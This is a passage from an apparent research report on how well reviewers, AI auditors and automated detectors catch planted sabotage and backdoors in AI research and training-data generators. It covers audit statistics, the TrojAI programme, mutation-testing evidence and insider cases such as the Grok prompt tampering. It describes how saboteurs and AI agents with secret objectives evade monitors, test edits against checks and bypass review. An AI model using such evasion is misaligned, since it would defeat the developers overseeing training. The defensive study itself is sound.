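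25 people carried out 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged projects and 49 of honest ones. Each auditor received the research question, the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and usually two audits by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Auditors could use other AI tools and run any experiments they liked. They had 90 minutes of working time, not counting time spent only waiting for a program to finish. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They gave an overall probability of sabotage, five guesses at the mechanism, and a proposed fix for each guess.

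### Catches and false alarms

The auditors' median probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% range of 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than guessing. The next table shows what would happen if a company investigated every project above a given probability.

| Investigate if the auditor's probability is at least | Audits of sabotaged projects flagged | Audits of honest projects flagged |
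|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| 54% | 28 of 55 (51%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |

The percentages of sabotaged and honest projects that get flagged never differ by more than about 20 percentage points. At a threshold that catches half of the sabotage, the company would have to investigate nearly a third of its honest projects. If one project in a hundred were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flags at that threshold would be correct.

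More time helped auditors little, if at all. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the increase could be due to chance. Auditors learned the correct answer after each audit, yet their later audits were not clearly better. They also were not noticeably more suspicious when the sabotage changed a project's conclusions more drastically.

Honest research is hard to distinguish from sabotage because it also contains bugs, abandoned attempts and questionable choices. The researchers deliberately left the honest projects imperfect, so an auditor who found a real flaw still had to decide whether someone had put it there on purpose. A change to a generator is usually much smaller than a research project, so it should contain fewer innocent flaws to confuse a reviewer. But a new set of model weights could have many unexplained side effects.

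### Naming the mechanism

The 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 separate mechanisms. The researchers classed 17 as major, meaning that correcting the conclusion required fixing them, and 16 as minor. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a mechanism, counting each mechanism once per audit of its project. They fully identified the mechanism in 27 of these (17%) and partly identified it in another 14. In 22 of the 55 audits, they found none of the sabotage.

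The auditors sometimes succeeded because the saboteur made a mistake. One project tested whether a model could predict how further training would change another model's behaviour. The saboteur made the predictor learn too slowly, then ran a check in which a faster setting worked noticeably better. All five auditors found this flaw within 30 minutes, but none found the project's other two major flaws, so fixing what they had found would have left much of the sabotage in place. A company that reviews a generator can avoid this problem by rejecting the whole change, but if its suspicions are usually wrong, it will mostly reject sound changes.

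Several auditors together found more mechanisms than one auditor alone. The researchers gave full credit for each mechanism that an auditor identified and half credit for a partial answer. A single audit earned 22% of the possible credit on average. Combining the best answers from two audits raised this to 34%, and combining the best from all of a project's audits (three to six) raised it to 47%. Even together, the human auditors missed 16 of the 33 mechanisms.

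Short reviews by several people may also be better than one long review. For major mechanisms, three 30-minute reports together earned 39% of the credit, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. But three reports can include up to 15 guesses, rather than five. The calculation also assumes somebody can pick out the right guesses. Of the human guesses about sabotaged projects, 64 matched a planted mechanism and 195 did not, and auditors were only slightly more confident in the correct ones. A company would therefore have to test many suggested fixes, most of which would not help.

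### AI auditors

The researchers also had nine AI models audit every project twice. The three models that identified the most mechanisms did better than the people in the study, while weaker models did about as well as the people or worse.

| Auditor | AUROC | Mechanisms fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
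| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% |

The models achieved this without running experiments or being told the correct answer after each audit. However, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were newer than any model the human auditors could use, so the table doesn't show how people would do with the best available help. With only ten research questions, all the differences from the human scores could be due to chance. The researchers developed the AI auditors' instructions using the first four questions, which might have inflated the AI scores, but without those questions Fable's AUROC was 0.79 and the human auditors' was 0.51.

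People and models often found different things. People found one mechanism that every model missed, and models found several that no person found. It therefore makes sense to use both, even if the models are better on average. But when the researchers combined every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 mechanisms, including five of the major ones, were still not fully identified.

Two other exercises, both summarised in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, used AI agents as saboteurs. In *ResearchArena* (Libon and colleagues, 2026), AI monitors caught more sabotage when they could run and test what the saboteur had made, but still missed some attacks. In *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026), agents with secret objectives worked on training a successor model. They could give it unwanted properties without harming its performance on the main task,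 and some of their attacks evaded monitors that read a record of their work. Both results support testing a generator's outputs as well as reading the changes that produced them.

### What the saboteur knew and chose

One person created all of the sabotage in the Redwood study, so the results might be quite different with another saboteur. The statistical ranges don't include this uncertainty, because they only describe how the results would vary with other research questions and auditors.

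The saboteur also knew the honest answer to each question before trying to distort it. This was an advantage, because research results are hard to predict. For six of the projects, researchers who tried to predict the findings were fully right about 40% of the time. The saboteur had written down sabotage plans before doing the honest research, but didn't use the favourite idea in half of the sabotaged projects with such plans. Seven of the ten included major mechanisms that the saboteur devised only after seeing the honest result.

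An insider sabotaging a new research project would usually lack this knowledge, but someone altering a generator would have it, because anyone with access can run the clean version and see what it normally produces. In this respect, the study's saboteur is more like a red team in a planted-edit exercise than like an insider sabotaging new research.

The study put the saboteur at a disadvantage by requiring an attack on every project assigned for sabotage. A real saboteur could do honest work until a good opportunity came. To estimate the effect of this requirement, the researchers used the saboteur's ratings, from 0 to 4, of how easy each attack would be to catch. The saboteur gave these ratings after finishing the attacks but before seeing any audits, and they matched the auditors' actual success moderately well.

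Neither people nor AI models identified any mechanism, even partly, in the two attacks that the saboteur rated hardest to catch. (The researchers counted two nearly identical versions of one attack as a single attack.) But the auditors were no less suspicious of these attacks, so they apparently sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The human AUROC was 0.75 for these attacks, compared with 0.59 for all the rated attacks, and the average for the AI models was 0.64, compared with 0.62.

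Two attacks are too few to show that this would happen regularly. The saboteur also rated them only after finishing them, so the result doesn't show that anyone could recognise a safe opportunity in advance. The result is still a good reason to score suspicion and identification separately. A company that acted only on accusations with a correct explanation would have missed both attacks, while acting on suspicion alone might have stopped them but would also have meant many false alarms.

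### No honest version to compare

The auditors judged one project at a time. Every sabotaged project had an honest counterpart, but no auditor received both versions. The 0.59 therefore measures how well people recognise sabotage without another version to compare, not how well they would do in a differential test.

Reviewers who had both reports would have seen immediately that they conflicted. When AI models compared each sabotaged report with its honest counterpart, their ratings of the difference ranged from 5.3 to 8.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the median project, the answers differed on 73% of the specific questions that both reports addressed.

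If reports had conflicted, the reviewers could not have known from the conflict alone which one to believe. Honest researchers can also reach different conclusions, and the study included only one honest attempt at each question, so it can't show how much disagreement is normal. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having an AI model repeat a project without seeing the original results so that an auditor could use its findings for comparison.

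Rerunning the old version of a generator takes far less work than repeating a research project, which can take days or weeks, and reviewers can do it many times to measure the generator's normal variation. They also know which version came first. These advantages should make sabotage easier to find than it was for the Redwood auditors, but nobody has measured by how much.

### A contest between automatic detectors

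Software can examine many more cases than people can. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reviews TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Test teams hid backdoors in models for images, text, cybersecurity data and reinforcement-learning tasks, and later in large language models. They planted some through triggers and others by directly changing a model's weights or structure. Research groups then submitted programs to detect which models had backdoors, and the test teams ran these programs on data withheld from the groups.

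The detectors worked on finished models and did not search the training data for poison. The programme's organisers chose this approach because many organisations use models from outside suppliers and can't see how the models were trained. Not having the training data makes the task harder than the one three of the Anthropic teams solved with its help.

Two kinds of detector emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models that could be compared with reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition,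 especially as the models grew.

Methods that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another. A detector for image models, for example, needed a lot of new work before it could handle language. A company shouldn't assume that a tool with good results elsewhere will work on its data generator, even if the general idea is the same.

The programme also found what its researchers call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a weakness just like a planted backdoor. A detector can therefore find a real problem in a model that nobody sabotaged.

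Large language models are still the hardest case. They accept a nearly endless variety of inputs, and their triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that this makes the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The programme's successes with smaller models therefore offer little reassurance about generators of training data, most of which are large language models.

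### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The next table compares the four exercises by the five questions from the background section, along with their main results.

| | Anthropic's hidden objective | Sandbagging game | Redwood's research projects | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the red team alter? | The training of one model | The abilities of two models out of five | 12 research projects out of 22 | Many models of several kinds |
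| What could reviewers compare? | No clean version, and no outside data | One trusted model, but not the suspects' originals | No honest version of the same project | Reference models, for some detectors |
| What did reviewers know? | To expect a hidden cause, but not what it was | That any model might be clean | That each project had a 50% chance of sabotage | Detectors had to judge unfamiliar models |
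| Did the red team prepare for the tests? | It trained the model to resist questioning | It designed models to defeat the expected methods | The saboteur knew the honest results | Test teams used many kinds of backdoor |
| Could reviewers raise false alarms? | No, there was no clean model | Yes, on three clean models | Yes, on ten honest projects | Yes, and natural weaknesses complicated the scoring |
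| Main result | Three of four teams succeeded | One model of five right, then two | AUROC of 0.59, with 17% of mechanisms fully identified | Trigger inversion arguably did best, but methods transferred poorly |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The 75% in Anthropic's game is the share of teams that solved a single case, and it could have been 0% or 100% with a different model. The score in the sandbagging game includes correct verdicts on clean models as well as altered ones. In the Redwood study, auditors named a particular mechanism in 17% of the chances they had, but an auditor could miss most of the mechanisms in a project and still be certain that someone had sabotaged it.

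The exercises also differ less in the amount of evidence they provide than in their number of reviews. The 55 audits of sabotaged projects cover 12 projects by one saboteur, so they aren't independent tests. Weighting each exercise by its number of reviews would give that person's habits a lot of influence over the average.

Comparisons within an exercise are more informative because more conditions stay the same. Access to training data seems to have turned failure into success in the Anthropic game. Further training exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game, and additional auditors found more mechanisms in the Redwood study. None of the three exercises with human reviewers compared people who had a clean version of the altered system with people who didn't, which is the comparison that matters most for a differential test. A planted-edit exercise could make this comparison by giving some blue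 teams both versions of a generator and others only the new one.

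## What planted faults have shown in software and security

A blue team that catches planted edits might still miss real sabotage. Software testers have a similar worry about the faults they plant, but they can check whether it is justified by comparing those faults with the many that programmers have introduced by accident.

### Estimating what remains

In error seeding, testers add known faults to a program and measure what share of them a review finds. They use that share to estimate how many natural faults the review missed. Suppose they plant 40 faults, and the review finds 30 of them along with 60 natural ones. If the review is equally good at finding both kinds, it caught 75% of the natural faults too. The program therefore had 60 / 0.75 = 80 natural faults, and 20 remain.

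The estimate depends on planted and natural faults being equally easy to find. If the review catches natural faults half as often as planted ones, the program had 160 natural faults and 100 remain.

The formula is also useless for something as rare as sabotage. If a blue team finds no real sabotage, the formula gives an estimate of zero, whether the team caught 12 of 20 planted edits or only one. The detection rate is still worth knowing for a generator, but a company needs some other basis for judging how common sabotage is.

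### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, uses artificial faults to grade a set of tests. A tool makes many mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change each, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

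*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) describes two assumptions behind mutation testing. The first is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. This doesn't apply to a saboteur. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

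In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the second assumption on 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests before and after someone added a test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute, the new test should also detect mutants that the old tests missed. It did for 73% of the faults. The researchers thought better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of the other 95, but they saw no obvious rule for the remaining 63.

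The 73% is somewhat inflated, because a new test often runs code that the old tests never reached, where it is bound to kill some mutants. Among the new tests that reached no new code, 40% killed no additional mutants, and the average number of additional mutants killed was only two.

Later studies have examined how many mutants closely resemble a real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (Gay and Salahirad, 2023) graded the match by which tests failed and why. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2023) looked for mutants that behave like security flaws. *LLMorpheus* (2024) summarises a similar study of security flaws, which counted a mutant as a strong match if it failed the same tests as the flaw for the same reasons.

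| Study | Real faults | Real faults with a close match | Mutants that closely match a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 ordinary faults | 51% | 9.9% |
| Garg and Degiovanni | 45 security flaws | 56% | 3.9% |
| Study summarised in *LLMorpheus* | 45 security flaws | 71% | 1.2% of those that tests can kill |

The definitions differ, but in each study at least half of the real faults had a close match among the mutants, and only a small minority of the mutants closely matched a real fault. Mutation testing can tolerate this because it uses thousands of mutants, but a red team that plants 20 edits can't, because at these rates about two randomly chosen edits, or perhaps none, would resemble a real fault.

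The wider evidence mostly supports the coupling effect. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found the effect in production software at Google. However, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, who compared ways to choose which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

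Language models can make artificial faults more realistic. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 851 real Java bugs and found that mutants written by language models had a real-bug detection rate of 76%, compared with 44% for mutants made by fixed rules. The models also produced a much wider variety of changes, but many more of their mutants failed to compile. A red team could also ask a model for a wide range of planted edits, but it would need to check that each one works. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) trains models on 13,760 mutants that tests for real bugs can detect. A red team has no comparable public collection of sabotaged generators to learn from.

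### When planted bugs are too easy

Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, can find most planted bugs and still miss natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of their targets, built from ten open-source programs, contained 978 planted bugs, and the fuzzers found 828 of them. The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, but the fuzzers found none of these.

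The count of zero natural bugs found exaggerates the difference. Most of the natural bugs could be detected only with a memory checker, which wasn't switched on, and the 17 in one program could appear only under settings that the experiment didn't use. Some of the programs had also been through years of fuzzing, which had presumably removed the easy bugs. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in one program.

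But Bundt and colleagues also found that, in the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers reached easily. The planting tool follows the path of a working input to prove that each bug can be triggered. By contrast, a fuzzer would have had to get through at least two more functions to reach either of the two natural bugs that the researchers traced by hand.

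A red team that must demonstrate the effect of every planted edit could easily fall into the same habit, because edits that change many outputs are the quickest to confirm. Those edits are also the easiest for reviewers to find. The organiser could reduce this bias by giving the red team enough computing time to confirm edits with rare triggers.

Reviewers can also learn the habits of whoever plants the faults. Many of the planted bugs were triggered only when the input contained a particular number stored in the program. In day-long runs, a popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when it had a list of numbers extracted from the program. The list made AFL much better at finding bugs planted by this tool, but not necessarily at finding bugs in general. A blue team that plays repeatedly against one red team may likewise improve mainly at catching that team's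 faults.

Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) concluded that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while mutants were similar to real ones. So no standard correction can turn a detection rate for planted faults into one for real faults.

### Faults in systems that learn

Conventional mutation testing assumes that a program gives the same result each time. Training the same neural network twice can produce different models, so a test may expose a fault in one copy and miss it in the next. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained every model several times and measured how often each test input exposed the fault. They compared 86 real faults with two kinds of artificial fault, one introduced into the data or code before training and the other into the finished model.

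Artificial faults introduced before training were more realistic than those introduced afterwards. For the best types, an input that exposed the artificial fault had about a 60% chance of also exposing the real one, compared with about 50% at best for faults introduced after training. The sets of inputs that exposed the artificial and real faults typically overlapped by only 15% to 25%. The match was even weaker for the 19 faults in data, which most resemble what a corrupted generator would cause.

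A red team should therefore make its edit where a saboteur would, such as in the prompt or the filter, and let the generator run normally. Inserting suspicious examples into the finished dataset would be quicker but probably less realistic. The team should also run the altered generator several times and report how often reviewers would catch the edit. Ahmed and colleagues' scoring is harder to copy, because they could check each prediction against a correct answer, and most requests to a generator don't have one.

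### People reviewing code

Experiments with human reviewers suggest that experienced people miss serious flaws in short pieces of code. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines that contained one of two security flaws. One flaw let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money for them. Reviewers found the other, which textbooks often use as an example, much more easily. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still missed it.

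Braz and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

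Reviewers' expectations can greatly affect what they find. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two vulnerabilities in a code change and divided 150 reviewers into four groups. Both vulnerabilities could expose sensitive data. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those three also received a security checklist, which for one group was tailored to the planted flaws. Telling reviewers to focus on security made detection eight times as likely, but neither checklist significantly improved it further.

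A blue team in a planted-edit exercise knows that it is looking for sabotage, so its detection rate probably overstates what the company's reviewers would achieve on an ordinary day. A simple instruction may close much of the gap, but it might help less with sabotage than with these vulnerabilities, because they were of well-known types that a developer could recognise from the code alone, whereas a single mention of Tellworth looks normal.

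### Searching for something rare

Many exercises alter half of their cases, while a reviewer may encounter real sabotage only once in a career. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for an object become much less accurate when the object rarely appears.

The effect can be large. In a mobile game in which players inspect luggage, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rare items, which may account for part of the difference.

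*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), a follow-up to Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, disputes the cause of the misses. It found that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Many realised their mistake at once, and when the researchers let them correct their last answer, they missed far fewer targets. Other experiments suggest that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and also give up the search sooner. A company could correct for the demand for stronger evidence by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but that would not help when reviewers stop looking before they find any evidence.

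These were quick searches of pictures, and a reviewer who spends a day on one generator may behave quite differently. Boredom doesn't affect statistical tests, but a person still has to decide which tests to run and whether to take their alarms seriously, and could well become careless after a year of false alarms.

An exercise can measure this by hiding planted edits among ordinary changes. It would take a lot of work, since 20 planted edits at a rate of one in 50 would require 1,000 reviews. The planted edits might also improve the reviews, because reviewers who find one every few weeks have a reason to keep looking.

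### Unannounced tests

Undercover testers already check airport security in this way, by trying to carry forbidden items through checkpoints run by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The inspector general of the TSA's parent department (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) reported that such tests had found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but kept the failure rate secret. Fortune (2017) repeated an anonymous source's estimate of about 80%, and IFSEC Global, a trade publication, reported 95% for a similar investigation two years earlier.

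These figures have appeared without the details needed to interpret them, such as the number of tests and how well the testers hid the items. In 2013, according to Good Morning America, the head of the TSA described the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that real terrorists could not. That is a fair reason not to use the testers' success rate to predict how often real terrorists would get past airport security. It applies less to a data generator, because an employee who works on the generator may well know how colleagues review it.

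Covert airport tests examine the whole system under normal conditions, which a scheduled exercise can't do, and they have official permission. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota caused an uproar by testing the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without asking them, to see whether they would accept patches (proposed code changes) that secretly introduced bugs. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that the researchers sent five patches from two accounts with false identities.

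None of the deliberately buggy code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But a senior developer asked the kernel project to stop accepting the university's patches and to re-examine all its earlier contributions. Developers began removing earlier contributions, most of which turned out to be honest. The university later apologised for the extra work and called the research project "inappropriately designed". Five patches were too few to give a useful detection rate.

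A company can keep the surprise without repeating this mistake. Reviewers can agree in advance that some of the changes they see over the coming year will be tests, without knowing which ones. The organiser has to confine the planted edits to a copy of the pipeline, as in a scheduled exercise. This takes particular care in an unannounced test, because the reviewers believe they are approving a real change, and approved changes normally go into use.

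## How planted edits compare with those of a capable insider

The detection rate in a planted-edit exercise applies to a real saboteur only if the red team can do roughly what a capable insider could. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned synthetic data and corrupted AI evaluators among the ways a rogue insider could manipulate the training of future models. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders begin with legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Insiders may also be able to study the filters that clean the training data and write poisoned examples to get past them.

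### Six abilities

A capable insider has six abilities that a red team may lack. The table gives examples of experiments that granted or withheld each one, including the sabotaged research projects in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (the Redwood study).

| Ability | Granted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Know the tests | The sandbagging game, where the red team built its models to defeat the expected methods | Egler and colleagues, whose attackers prepared only for content filters |
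| Try edits against the tests | Ding and colleagues, who kept only rubric edits that passed a benchmark | The Redwood study, where the saboteur finished the attacks before seeing any audits |
| Choose the moment | None in full | Nearly all, because the organisers decided which cases to alter |
| Hide an edit in useful work | *Phantom Transfer*, which combined it with a request for short answers | *Don't Change My View*, which made no other change |
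| Spread an edit over several changes | In part, the Redwood study, with several flaws in some projects | Su and colleagues, who altered one component at a time |
| Influence the reviewers or the reference version | In part, the Redwood study, where the saboteur wrote the report that auditors read | Su and colleagues, whose list of approved components was always genuine |

If the person planting the edits lacks an ability that a capable insider would have, the measured detection rate will usually be too high. Knowledge of the tests is probably the easiest advantage for an insider to acquire. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see technical details of many projects. If a company keeps its review scripts with the rest of its code, any engineer may be able to look up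 which outputs the reviewers compare.

An insider who can also run the tests in private has a much larger advantage. Suppose an automated check catches 90% of edits of a certain kind. An insider who tries 20 variants has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the variants succeed or fail independently. But human reviewers are harder to practise on, and private trials may leave traces in the company's logs.

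An insider can also choose when to attack, which can matter just as much. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of edits attached to simple changes and 30% of those attached to complicated ones. An exercise with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 60%, but an insider who waits for a complicated change would be caught only 30% of the time. The Redwood study found signs of this effect in how often reviewers named the mechanism, but not in how often they were suspicious. An organiser could allow for it by asking the red team to pick twenty changes it would be willing to attack, then randomly leaving ten of them clean. If the red team attacked its favourites and the clean cases came from the rest, reviewers could score well just by suspecting every complicated change.

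Several of the highest detection rates come from experiments where the planted edit was the only change. A planted-edit exercise corrects this by attaching the edit to a declared change, but a real insider may also write the declared change. Someone who wants to hide favourable mentions of Tellworth could first propose a new writing style that alters every answer. A red team that must use the organiser's declared change can't do this, so even a well-designed exercise may be too easy for the reviewers.

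*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how an attack can span several stages of training. In one experiment, poisoned examples first train a judge to prefer harmful answers when a trigger is present. The same examples appear again when a language model is trained against that judge. A reviewer responsible for only one stage would see only part of the attack.

Spreading an edit across several reviews can also make it more likely to be caught. If five reviews each have an independent 10% chance of catching their part, the company has a 41% chance of noticing at least one. An exercise that doesn't allow spreading therefore overstates the detection rate only if the parts look harmless enough that spreading lowers the overall chance of detection.

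Almost no experiment lets the attacker interfere with the review itself. In the Redwood study, the organisers guaranteed that the research question, its motivation and the spending limits were genuine, and a logging system recorded the saboteur's commands. An employee who maintains the logs, picks the trusted old version or approves colleagues' changes could undermine all of this evidence. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes executives among the people a model might secretly serve. It mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behaviour could also arise without anyone planting it.

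### Where exercises favour the attacker

Some experiments give the attacker more control over the training data than an insider would have. In the main experiments of *Phantom Transfer*, every training example came from the altered generator. An insider who edits a generator controls all of its output, but a company would normally mix that output with other data. Mixing should weaken the effect on the trained model, so these experiments may overstate the harm. They don't understate the detection rate for a differential test, because reviewers compare the generator's outputs before any mixing.

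An insider who can add only a few examples also has fewer behaviours to choose from when sabotaging a model. Lamerton and Roger found that a model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase much more easily than it learned a secret loyalty with conditions. The loyalty appeared in 70% to 77% of the relevant conversations only after training on the full file of about 60,000 examples. A saboteur with an ambitious goal may therefore have to leave much more evidence for reviewers to find.

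The saboteur in the Redwood study knew the honest results in advance, but so would anyone who can run the clean generator.

A red team also faces no punishment if it is caught, whereas a real insider risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, and so may make a smaller edit or give up the idea. A detection rate that looks poor in an exercise might still deter an employee who worries about losing their career. It would probably have less effect on a foreign agent who expects to leave the country.

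Exercises also often restrict the defenders. The blue teams in Anthropic's game couldn't use outside data, and those in the sandbagging game couldn't compare the suspect models with one another. Investigators at a company can do both, as well as read access logs, question staff and suspend accounts. These restrictions lower the measured detection rate, but nobody has measured whether this outweighs the effect of the abilities that red teams lack.

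### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice reported in 2025 that somebody had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes the change in February. Users read Grok's prompt, which xAI left open to the public, and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. The company removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

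Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. It was a very easy change to catch, since the instruction stated its purpose in plain English. Outsiders caught it by reading the prompt, without needing to compare Grok's old and new answers.

Grok's outputs did expose the change in May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes users who asked about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match and received replies about white people in South Africa. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that somebody changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic.

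Anyone could see that these answers were wrong without a reference version. A differential test would almost certainly have caught the change too, because it affected questions on so many subjects. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. A test that runs only when an engineer submits a change would miss a change that was never submitted. To catch it, a company would have to keep asking the live system the same questions and comparing the answers with those of the approved version.

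xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. Such a team could quickly notice another burst of off-topic politics, but it would be much less likely to notice a preference for one toaster company.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that the published history was incomplete. xAI had blamed antisemitic replies from Grok on a prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", but that instruction appeared nowhere in the history. Willison thought xAI's manual process for updating the record was inadequate, and the gap may have been an oversight. Even so, anyone who used the published prompts as the clean version in a differential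 test would have had the wrong baseline.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern of deliberately disrupting the training of AI models. Wang and Jin cite an internal memo alleging that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 because they were unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

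The public learned of the case in October, after posts about it spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports claims of up to $10 million in damage and interference with 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated". In its statement, quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company said the interference affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large models. However, Insurance Journal (2024) describes the lawsuit as being over an attack on infrastructure for training large language models, so the target is unclear.

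It is also unclear how ByteDance traced the problem. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the company's machine-learning team struggled to find the source. Some of the social media posts claimed that the intern attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. If so, the intern could have learned what the investigators suspected and steered them elsewhere, which hardly any exercise allows. None of these accounts mentions a comparison of outputs.

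This sabotage differed from the Tellworth edit. Disrupted training usually attracts attention because models fail to improve or programs crash, but it is hard to show that somebody caused the failures on purpose. An altered generator that still produces good training data gives nobody a reason to investigate.

### The cases nobody knows about

A prominent insider case in 2026 involved alleged spying rather than tampering. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team searching for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder in an OpenAI conference room on 30 September. The company traced it to an engineer, whom the FBI arrested in October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing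 spies*, the engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

The device was built to evade detection, and OpenAI found it because a team went looking. By contrast, users discovered both changes to Grok, which has a large audience of people who enjoy posting its strange answers. A data generator has no such audience, so if reviewers miss an edit to its prompt, perhaps no one will read the affected text before a model trains on it.

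Known cases are mostly the ones that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to what a capable insider would do. A saboteur who tested an edit against the company's checks and hid it in useful work would be less likely to appear in the news. A security consultant told Mint that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but that is a guess that can't be checked against the public record. The known cases do show that reviewers can miss even a crude change, and that an insider may bypass them altogether. An exercise that starts when the blue team receives a change doesn't test whether an insider could bypass the reviewers.

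### Adding the abilities one at a time

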